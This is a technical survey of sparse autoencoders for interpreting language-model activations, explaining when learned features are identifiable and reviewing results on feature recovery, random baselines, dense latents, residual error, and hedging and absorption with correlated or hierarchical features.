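Researchers can check a probe against the labels they trained it on, but a sparse autoencoder has no labels and must find both the feature directions and their coefficients. Many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations, so a low reconstruction error doesn't mean that the autoencoder has found the ground-truth features. The features are identifiable only if the data and the stated assumptions allow a single solution, up to the order and scale of the features, and even then training may not find it.

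### Four ways to keep most latents at zero

The encoder computes u = Wₑx + bₑ and then sets most entries of u to zero to get the latents z. The ReLU and the penalty on the sum of the latents are one way to do this. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats the common designs as variants of one problem. Four of these designs differ mainly in how they make z sparse.

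| Design | How u becomes z | Sparsity penalty | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Negative entries become zero | λ × the sum of the entries of z | Varies |
| TopK | Only the k largest entries stay | None | k |
| BatchTopK | In a batch of n inputs, only the n × k largest entries stay | None | k on average |
| JumpReLU | An entry stays only if it exceeds its latent's learned threshold | λ × the number of active latents | Varies |

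The L1 penalty makes active latents too small. If a single latent has the right direction and the true coefficient is a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a coefficient of 1 is estimated as 0.9, and any coefficient below 0.1 is set to zero. The decoder vectors also need a fixed length, because otherwise training could halve every latent and double the length of every decoder vector, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

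JumpReLU leaves the surviving entries unchanged. A count of active latents provides no gradient to train on, so JumpReLU uses a smoothed version of the count. TopK needs no penalty but uses the same number of latents for every input, however simple or complex. BatchTopK lets some inputs in a batch use more latents than others.

### Why sparsity can single out the directions

For some data, no method could find the true directions. Let two sources s₁ and s₂ be independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1, and consider

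t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The variables t₁ and t₂ are also normally distributed with variance 1. They are uncorrelated and jointly normal, so they are independent. The same activations could therefore have come from t₁ and t₂, whose directions lie at 45 degrees to the original ones. Any other rotation works too, because the cloud of points is round, and more data would not help identify the original directions.

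Independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, avoids this problem by assuming that the sources are independent and that at most one of them is normally distributed. Suppose each source is zero on 90% of inputs and positive on the rest. Now t₂ is zero whenever t₁ is, so t₁ and t₂ are no longer independent, which shows that they are the wrong coordinates. But in its standard form, this method handles no more sources than there are dimensions, so it can't recover features in superposition.

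Dictionary learning can handle more features than dimensions because it relies on sparsity. For example, if there are four features in three dimensions and exactly two are active at a time, inputs with features A and B lie in one plane, and inputs with A and C lie in another. These planes meet in a line along the direction of A. The plane for A and D also contains this line, and the same is true of every feature: three planes meet along its direction. The plane for A and B also meets the plane for C and D in a line, but that line isn't a feature's direction, and no third plane contains it.

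This argument requires features to appear in varied combinations, but they don't have to be statistically independent. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) assumes that for every feature, some pairs of inputs share that feature and no other. It also assumes that the coefficients vary enough within each combination.

Two features that always fire together violate this assumption. If their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are either both present with strength a or both absent, a single latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct every activation exactly. Its value is 1.41a when the features are present and 0 when they are absent. This solution uses one active latent instead of two and lowers the L1 penalty from 2a to 1.41a, so training a sparse autoencoder favors merging the features.

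Varying the two features' strengths separately is not enough to fix this. Suppose that whenever they fire, each has a strength between 1 and 2. Latents with the directions (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) can reconstruct all these activations without negative values, and the L1 penalty is about 25% lower than with the true directions, so the wrong pair achieves a lower value of the training objective.

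### How much overlap the guarantees allow

Even when the directions are known, an activation may have more than one sparse description. In the example with three spokes, features 1 and 2 together gave the same activation as feature 3 with a coefficient of −1.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states a classical condition under which no activation has two different descriptions with at most k active features each. The condition is that the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, is greater than 2k. If an activation had two such descriptions, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, so the spark would be at most 2k.

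The spark of a large dictionary is very hard to compute, so a simpler guarantee uses the largest overlap μ, meaning the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Among 2k directions of length 1, each overlaps with 2k − 1 others. If (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, these overlaps are too small for the directions to cancel, so a description with k active features is unique when

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

The limit on overlap is 0.2 for three active features and 0.143 for four. If the largest overlap in a dictionary is 0.15, the guarantee therefore covers at most three active features. Autoencoders use far more in practice. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) mostly studies autoencoders with 50 to 60 active latents. For 50, the limit is about 0.01, but two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma 2 2B typically overlap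 by about 0.02.

Recovery can still succeed beyond this limit. Like the bounds for linear probes, the limit covers the worst case, in which every pair of directions overlaps as much as the pair that overlaps most. It also doesn't use the constraint that coefficients can't be negative.

Nelson and colleagues replace the worst case with a condition on the feature combinations that actually occur. For any two inputs, changing the coefficients of the features active in either one must change the activation by roughly the same amount. They prove that if two autoencoders meet this condition, reconstruct the activations well and receive inputs with varied feature combinations, their directions and latent values must be nearly the same. Researchers can estimate the condition from an autoencoder's latents. But agreement between two autoencoders is only a prerequisite for having found the ground-truth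 features, because both could be wrong in the same way.

### When a network produces sparse sums in the first place

These guarantees assume that activations are sums of sparse features. Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask in *Complete or Sparse* when training would produce such activations, studying networks that classify inputs generated from hidden variables. Suppose the labels depend on these variables only through n′ separate linear combinations. If the layer has at least n′ dimensions, the best possible activations are a linear function of the variables, apart from any part that the output ignores. But each neuron may still respond to a mixture of variables. Zhou and Klindt prove that there are two ways to get from such a mixture to the individual variables.

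Without superposition, when there are as many neurons as variables, one way to make each neuron match a single variable is to require non-negative activations and penalize large ones. Suppose two independent variables are exponentially distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron that responds to one of them has a mean square of 2. A neuron that responds to their sum divided by √2 has the same variance but a mean of 1.41, so its mean square is 3. Mixing the variables therefore incurs a larger penalty, and negative weights can't be used to cancel the higher mean because they could make the activation negative. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, individual neurons came to match individual variables only when the variables were sparse and both the variables and the network's activations were non-negative.

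The other route allows more variables than neurons. If at most k variables are active at once and the spark of the mixing matrix is greater than 2k, the network's activations preserve enough information for dictionary learning to recover every variable. This is what users of sparse autoencoders hope for, but the layer still needs at least n′ dimensions, where n′ is the number of combinations of the variables that the output needs. If it has fewer, the best activations are generally a non-linear function of the variables. In a simulation with n′ = 8, non-linear networks did better than linear ones with two, four or six dimensions, and the advantage disappeared at eight. Superposition is therefore compatible with a linear sum of features only if the layer has at least n′ dimensions, and nobody has shown that a language model meets this condition.

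### What the objective rewards

The theorems so far start from data with a known structure. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, instead asks which dictionaries could be optimal for any data at all. Using the L1 objective with an ideal encoder, Dorrell rules out a dictionary if some small change to it would lower the loss.

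For two latents, the resulting condition is fairly simple. Take the values of latent 2 on all the inputs where latent 1 is off, subtract latent 2's overall average, and divide by that average (assuming that latent 2 is sometimes zero). Minus the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie between the smallest and largest of these numbers. Three cases show what this means:

- If the latents are sparse and independent, latent 2 takes its full range of values while latent 1 is off. The numbers run from −1 to at least 1, so any angle between the directions is allowed.
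- If latent 2 never falls below half its average while latent 1 is off, the smallest number is −0.5. The directions must then be at least 60 degrees apart.
- If latent 2 is always off when latent 1 is, the only number is −1. The cosine must be 1, so the two latents have to share a direction.

The last case confirms that an optimal dictionary can't separate features that always fire together, as in the example. Dorrell also finds that a wide enough dictionary would give each separate ray of data its own latent. The best set of latents therefore depends on how many the researcher allows, even if the network has a fixed list of features.

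Training may also stop at a dictionary that isn't optimal. Tang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when features are so sparse that they nearly always occur alone. For example, a TopK autoencoder with two latents and k = 1 may be trained on two features. If latent 1 has the higher entry in u for both features, latent 2 never fires, and latent 1's decoder direction becomes a weighted average of the two features. If the features are perpendicular and equally common, and latent 1 responds equally to both, the autoencoder reconstructs each feature as the point halfway between them, and the squared error is half of the feature's squared length. Small changes to the weights don't help, because latent 2 still doesn't fire and so receives no gradient. To revive such dead latents, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adds a second loss that trains them to reconstruct the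 error that the active latents leave.

The encoder causes a different kind of failure because it computes all the latents in a single step, so it can't use one latent's value to correct another. Nelson and colleagues measured the effect with artificial activations made from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. They trained each autoencoder several times and compared the runs. In a version of TopK that allows negative latents, matching decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.935, but of the latents active in either of two runs, only 49% were active in both. Computing the latents from the same dictionaries with an algorithm that picks one direction at a time raised this share to 91%. An autoencoder with a five-step encoder reached 99.7%.

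The improvement did not carry over to activations from the language model Pythia-160M, where the five-step encoder lowered the reconstruction error but made different runs agree less. (Disagreement between runs is common: Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found only 30% of features in common across runs in one large autoencoder.)

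*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that dictionary learning can recover a feature's direction without recovering when the feature is active, and vice versa. It also finds that the objective can favour merged or split features, so a better encoder or more data would not fix every failure.

### A test with 3,200 known features

With artificial data, researchers can check directly whether an autoencoder has found the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently with positive coefficients, and 20 were active on average. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active. The researchers tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka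 autoencoders, the last of which uses nested dictionaries of increasing size. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet these last three designs each explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider a reasonable reconstruction.

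TopK's success shows that the overlap guarantee is very pessimistic. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, but among 3,200 of them the largest overlap should be close to 0.5. At that overlap the guarantee covers only one active feature, yet TopK found nearly all the directions when 20 features were active. Its success also shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs must have failed because of their objectives or their training. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK differs only in applying the limit to a whole batch, so even this small change can decide whether an autoencoder finds any true features.

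TopK does not always find the same directions in different runs. In the artificial data of Nelson and colleagues, matching directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.61. The feature coefficients in this data could be negative, but a TopK latent cannot be, so TopK needs two latents to represent a feature that takes both signs.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which some features were much rarer than others. The most common fired on about one input in 16, and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

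The reconstruction loss barely rewards learning the remaining features. With these firing rates, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder could therefore miss more than half the features and lose hardly any explained variance. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for rare but important concepts in a language model, such as deception.

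The features in this experiment were independent and had random directions, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations between features would only make recovery harder. TopK also did best when they tested on a benchmark with correlated features.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures by training autoencoders with some parts frozen or restricted. The autoencoders had 73,728 latents and were trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline, the decoder directions were random and fixed, and the encoder learned as usual. In another, the encoder weights were random and fixed, and only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder learned. A third let the decoder directions move, but kept each one within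 37 degrees of its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. The second measure is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the single best latent for a concept. The third tests fact editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. Its score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

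| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Single-latent probe | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also measured how interpretable the latents are. One language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one whose decoder stayed near its random start. Even with a random encoder, predictions for about 30% of latents were more than 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

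Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders is too strong. The fully trained versions explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs. They were also significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of the 30 for editing.

The baseline with the best overall results is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can learn a great deal. In 2,304 dimensions, a direction that moves 37 degrees from its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours, compared with about 0.02 for a random pair. The fixed random decoder is a cleaner baseline, and it falls well short on explained variance and editing.

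The random baseline comes close to the trained autoencoder on probing, however, so a single-latent probe is a poor test of whether an autoencoder has learned real features. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will probably correlate with almost any concept by chance. High interpretability scores are also weak evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for random language models. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of these measures, not of sparse autoencoders as such, and suggest that anyone proposing a new design should report the same baselines.

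### Are real activations sparse?

An autoencoder returns a sparse description whether or not the activations are sparse, so sparsity needs a separate test. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, fitted a dictionary and then divided the sum of each activation's coefficients by the largest coefficient. If three features are equally active, the result is 3. In artificial data, counting the non-zero coefficients overestimated the number of active features because many coefficients were tiny. A second measure adds a penalty for the dictionary's reconstruction error.

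On artificial sparse data, both measures were close to the true number of active features up to about 20, then levelled off. They also distinguished sparse sums from three other kinds of data, including normally distributed noise. Deng and colleagues then applied the second measure to the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of three families of language models, and to every layer of four small BERT models. By that measure, all were much sparser than the noise, and the first and last layers were the sparsest in the BERT models.

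This is evidence that activations are not just noise, but it doesn't settle whether they are sparse. The noise varied equally in every direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Normally distributed data confined to a few dimensions would also need only a few coefficients, so a better comparison would use noise with the same covariance as the activations. Deng and colleagues warn that the measures can also miss sparsity. If there are many more features than dimensions, sparse sums begin to look normally distributed, and the measures can no longer distinguish them from normally distributed data. This may well be the case in a large language model.

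Small reconstruction errors are even weaker evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses them to justify assuming sparsity. Its error measure fell from 0.19 with 32 active latents to 0.13 with 128 in one text model, but only from 0.45 to 0.37 in one image model. A random decoder can explain 57% of the variance with 160 active latents, so errors like these provide little evidence without a baseline.

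### Latents that fire on much of the text

Some latents fire on a large share of tokens. In GPT-2, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the two densest latents were always the same. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more and more strongly towards the end of a text, and the other fired on about 35%, more strongly towards the beginning. Dense latents often came in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, which the paper describes as a suspected failure of training.

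Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents, which they defined as those firing on more than 10% of tokens, are an accident of training. Working with Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned very few dense latents. When they did the same with an equally large set of sparse latents, dense latents still appeared. The density therefore comes from the activations.

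The opposite pairs arise when a quantity varies in both directions along a line, because an autoencoder whose latents can't be negative needs one latent for each direction. Dorrell shows that such pairs follow from the dictionary-learning objective. The autoencoder then represents one continuous quantity in the model as two features. These pairs also use up part of the sparsity budget. With 50 active latents, ten such pairs could occupy ten of them on nearly every token.

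Sun and colleagues worked out what many dense latents do. Some track position in a sentence, paragraph or text, which is always relevant to predicting the next token. Near the output, others make words that start with a certain letter more or less likely. Another group lies in a part of the activation that has little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and at least one pair in this group helps regulate how certain the model is.

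The latents that are hardest to reconcile with the sparse sum seem to change meaning from one text to another. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs, and a language model judged which side of the pair each continuation resembled. The judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. These directions may record which of the current topics is active. If so, a fixed label for such a latent would be wrong even if its direction were accurate.

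### The error that remains

Making a dictionary wider reduces its reconstruction error, but apparently not to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that error falls with width along a curve that levels off above zero, and suggested that activations might contain a denser component, such as normally distributed noise.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows that if the variation in such a component spreads evenly over more dimensions, the share captured by a fixed number of active latents shrinks towards zero. With one latent per dimension and ten active at a time, the latents capture about a third of the variance in 100 dimensions but only about 7% in 1,000.

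Engels and colleagues tried to predict this unexplained error from the activation itself. A linear map predicted about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. This suggests that the dictionaries leave out whole subspaces that a linear method could capture. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries became wider, but in the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant at a given L0, even when the width changed by orders of magnitude. Larger and smaller autoencoders also mostly had high error on the same tokens.

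A new autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part had worse reconstruction and less interpretable latents than one trained on the predictable part, so the unpredictable part does not look like a collection of features that the original autoencoder had no room for. It also damaged the language model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. A better algorithm for choosing the active latents reduced it only slightly, so the one-step encoder is not the main cause. The remaining possible causes include a dense component and concepts that do not lie along single directions.

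Training autoencoders on narrower data mainly reduces the linearly predictable part of their error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders on clinical text and compared them with Gemma Scope, a set of general-purpose autoencoders for the same model. The clinical autoencoders had a smaller error, but a larger share of it was non-linear. A dictionary trained on one subject can therefore capture more of the linear structure, but reducing the rest of the error probably requires a different model of the activations.

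## Dictionary learning with correlated and hierarchical features

Sparse autoencoders can recover independent features from artificial data, but the guarantees for dictionary learning rely on the assumption that features occur in varied combinations. A hierarchy breaks this assumption because every input with the feature "owl" also has the feature "bird". An autoencoder can then reconstruct activations perfectly using latents that do not match the features, and its training objective often favours such latents.

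For example, a parent feature and a child feature might have perpendicular directions p and c, each with strength 1 whenever it is present. The child occurs on half of the inputs that contain the parent, and never without it. The activation is therefore p on half of these inputs and p + c on the other half. Because the directions are perpendicular, the features don't interfere, so any error comes from how they occur together.

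### Hedging: too few latents

Suppose that the autoencoder has a single latent and no offset. A latent with the direction p reconstructs the parent exactly but omits the child, so its squared error is 0 on the half of the inputs without the child and 1 on the half with it. The direction that minimizes the average error is the leading eigenvector of the average of xxᵀ over these inputs. In the coordinates of p and c, this average is the matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Its leading eigenvector is (0.85, 0.53), whose entries are its cosines with the parent and the child. A latent with this direction represents neither feature exactly, but it lowers the average error from 0.5 to 0.19.

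In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect and showed that correlation can cause it without a hierarchy. They trained autoencoders with one latent and a decoder offset on two perpendicular features, with the first present on 25% of inputs. If the latent fires at a fixed strength whenever the first feature is present, its best decoder direction is the difference between the mean input with that feature and the mean input without it. When the features are correlated, this direction includes part of the second feature, just as a probe's direction can include correlated concepts.

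| How the second feature occurs | Rate with the first | Rate without the first | Best decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 20% | f₁ |
| Only with the first | 20% | 0% | f₁ + 0.2 f₂ |
| More often with the first | 20% | 10% | f₁ + 0.1 f₂ |
| Less often with the first | 10% | 20% | f₁ − 0.1 f₂ |

The trained latents had the predicted signs in every case. A strong L1 penalty removed the leak only in the third case, where a mixed latent also fires on inputs that contain the second feature alone. In the second and fourth cases, mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often, so the penalty had no effect. When the autoencoder had two latents, it recovered both merely correlated features, which confirms that the shortage of latents was the cause.

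Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but autoencoders with millions of latents still miss some concepts, so they probably have too few latents. To look for hedging, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They then made two copies of each, added 64 latents to one copy, and continued training both on the same text. If an old latent's decoder direction had included a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component when a new latent learns the feature. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved within the subspace of the new latents, and subtracted the same quantity for random latents.

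The result was above zero at every width they tried, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much higher at widths of 4,096 and below. In one case they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links.

However, random latents are a lenient baseline. Training tends to move all latents along the directions where activations vary most, and new latents lie in those directions too, so some of the measured movement may be unrelated to hedging. The sharp rise at small widths is better evidence because hedging should produce such a rise.

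### Absorption: a parent latent with exceptions

With a second latent, the autoencoder can represent both features correctly, but it can also replace "parent plus child" by one combined latent with the direction (p + c)/√2. Both solutions reconstruct every activation exactly:

| Activation | Values of separate latents for p and c | Values of latents for p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
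| p + c | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

On inputs that contain the child, one latent is active instead of two and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, the same reduction as for two features that always fire together. The parent latent has to be inactive on these inputs, and the encoder weights p − c can make it so. Its decoder direction is still exactly p, so it looks like a perfect latent for the parent.

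Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this absorption and proved that nothing in the objective stands in its way. If the child's latent has taken over a fraction δ of the parent's direction, the L1 cost on p + c is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls continuously from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. (Their proof lets the decoder vectors lengthen, in which case the cost falls to 1.) In an experiment with four perpendicular features and four latents, the autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent. When one occurred only with another, it learned the combined latent, while the two remaining features were unaffected.

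Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, the parent latent still fired on inputs with the child, but only at 0.22 when both features had strength 1. The autoencoder used the parent latent to correct the combined latent, which cannot adjust the two strengths separately. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

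Chanin and colleagues tested language models on the first letter of a word because its labels are indisputable. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of various words and took the activations at each word's token. One Gemma Scope latent in layer 3 appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it catches, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe found the first letter in the activations.

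A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine with the probe for S was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter more than switching off any other latent did. After the researchers removed the latent's component along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that, for this one word, later layers use the absorbed component.

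They then counted such cases across hundreds of autoencoders. A word counted as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, all the main latents for its letter were inactive, and another latent that aligned slightly with the probe had by far the largest effect on the spelling. Every autoencoder they tested showed some absorption, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because the count misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the letter together. The method covers only spelling and cannot be used after layer 17, where the model has already moved the letter information to a later token.

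The combined latent may be correct. In the geometry that Park and colleagues found, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement, which is what a combined latent contains. The parent latent is misleading, because a researcher would label it "animal" when it excludes some kinds of animal that have their own latents. A monitor that relied on a latent for deception could have similar exceptions, and researchers would not find them by looking at the texts where the latent fires.

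### Too few or too many active latents

Even an autoencoder with enough latents can mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Suppose that features A and B are perpendicular and occur together as often as each occurs alone, and that the autoencoder has two latents but can use only one on any input. If the latents match the true directions, the squared error is 1 whenever both features are present, or 0.33 on average over the three kinds of input. The best solution keeps one latent at A and gives the other the direction 0.53 A + 0.85 B, which lowers the average to 0.13. The second latent is used both for B alone and for A with B. This is the same problem as in the hedging example, where there is only one latent, and it leads to the same mixture.

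*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, 11 of them active on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and with an L0 of 18, some were mixtures but many remained correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. Researchers often compare autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

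Autoencoders whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong features at the end.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that whenever some inputs have more active features than the budget allows, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. The proof covers autoencoders without offsets, where latents are always pushed towards positive mixtures of features. In their experiments, however, latents picked up negative components of features that rarely occurred with their own, and they did not mix features that were uncorrelated. The decoder offset in the experiments probably explains the difference. It already adds the average amount of every feature, so a latent only has to correct for how the other features differ from their averages when it fires.

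The true L0 of a language model is unknown, but the decoder can show signs of mixing. Latents that share a mixed-in component point in more similar directions, and in the artificial data the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0, this average rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Probes limited to a few latents also worked best near 200. Most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

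This is good evidence that many public autoencoders are too sparse, but weaker evidence that 200 is the correct L0. In one layer of Gemma, the average cosine was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. The best L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, it was near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. The measure also relies on the true directions being nearly perpendicular. If a model gives related concepts overlapping directions, which correlated data encourage, the dictionary with the smallest cosines may not be the correct one.

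The three errors also make it hard to choose an autoencoder's size and sparsity. More latents reduce hedging but increase absorption. A higher L0 reduces absorption and the mixing that occurs when L0 is too low, but an L0 that is too high also causes mixing.

### Autoencoders designed for hierarchy

Matryoshka autoencoders divide the latents into nested groups, such as the first 128 and the first 512. Training minimizes the sum of the groups' reconstruction errors, so the first group must reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. This discourages absorption. In the example with p and c, suppose the first group contains only the parent latent. If that latent doesn't fire on p + c, the first group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2, compared with 1 if the latent fires.

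The drawback is hedging. The first group is itself a very narrow autoencoder, and learning the mixture (0.85, 0.53) would reduce its reconstruction error further. Chanin and colleagues observed that hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore weighted the inner group's reconstruction error to balance the two effects. With one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 made the effects nearly cancel. When the children occurred at different rates, no single weight worked for all three.

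The researchers trained Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with five groups, where each group's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger group's. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than equal weights or an ordinary autoencoder on several measures, including probing with a single latent. Larger multiples scored better on a measure of how well latents separate correlated concepts, such as profession and gender, but the researchers could not explain why.

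Matching-pursuit autoencoders instead replace the one-step encoder with a repeated search. Each step finds the decoder direction with the largest dot product with what remains of the activation, then subtracts that component. With the right dictionary, the search would take p out of p + c and then find c. An input with 50 active latents needs 50 steps, which must run one after another. Nelson and colleagues got more consistent latents by using such a search with dictionaries they had already trained, but training with one does not guarantee the right dictionary.

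*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the latents by assigning each latent below the top level to a parent latent and setting the child to zero whenever the parent is zero. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, each level and those above it must reconstruct the activation together. During training, the method periodically moves latents that never fire to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors.

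Cao and colleagues also showed that a latent which fires only when another does may not represent a more specific version of the other's concept. One latent with no apparent meaning fired on 20% of tokens, and most narrower latents fired only when it did. Another latent responded to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", but one of the latents classed as its children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". It was classed as a child because the time latent was also weakly active on those words.

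They therefore added a condition on directions. They trained a linear probe to detect when the child latent fires, and treated its weights as the true direction of the child concept. The decoder directions of both child and parent had to have a high dot product with these weights. The political latent failed this test. By this standard, the tree autoencoder found many more coherent pairs than the other designs, and it performed about as well on the usual benchmarks.

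The design allows each latent only one parent, although a dog is both an animal and a pet. If a parent latent fails to activate on an input, none of its descendants can activate on that input either. The test for coherent pairs also relies on a probe's weights, which can pick up correlated concepts.

### A benchmark with correlation and hierarchy

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compares such designs on artificial activations whose features are known. Each activation has 768 dimensions and is a sum of about 34 active features out of 16,384, each with one direction. The directions are random except for a step that reduces their overlap, and a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in Gemma 2 2B.

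The features are far from independent. Most of them (10,880 of 16,384) belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and there are up to three levels below the root. A child can be active only when its parent is, at most one child of each parent can be active at a time, and a child activates more strongly when its parent does. Weak random correlations also link the features. Like words, the features vary widely in frequency, with targets from 0.05% to 40% of inputs.

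The researchers trained five autoencoder designs with 4,096 latents each on 200 million activations, at several values of L0 and with five random starts for each. They scored each latent by how well its firing predicted the feature closest to its direction. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly and many of their latents almost never fired at low L0. Logistic regression probes, trained on the same activations with the true labels, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

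Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its latents matched the features less well. Its flexible encoder seems to use chance overlaps between directions to fit the activations without finding the underlying features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the autoencoders' architectures and training, "not in the representation hypothesis". Autoencoders fail on the benchmark even though every feature has one direction and the features simply add up, which refutes the common defence that their failures on language models must come from non-linear features. But the benchmark can't show that the hypothesis holds for language models, where non-linear features could still add to the autoencoders' failures.

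The benchmark keeps linearity, addition and sparsity but drops statistical independence, so its results show as much about the independence assumption as about architecture. In the example with p and c, the correct dictionary and the absorbing one reconstruct the data equally well, but the absorbing one is sparser. Longer training or a more accurate encoder would not make the correct one score better on the objective. That requires an additional assumption about how features are organised, such as those built into Matryoshka and tree autoencoders. Probes avoid the problem because their labels specify which inputs contain the parent.

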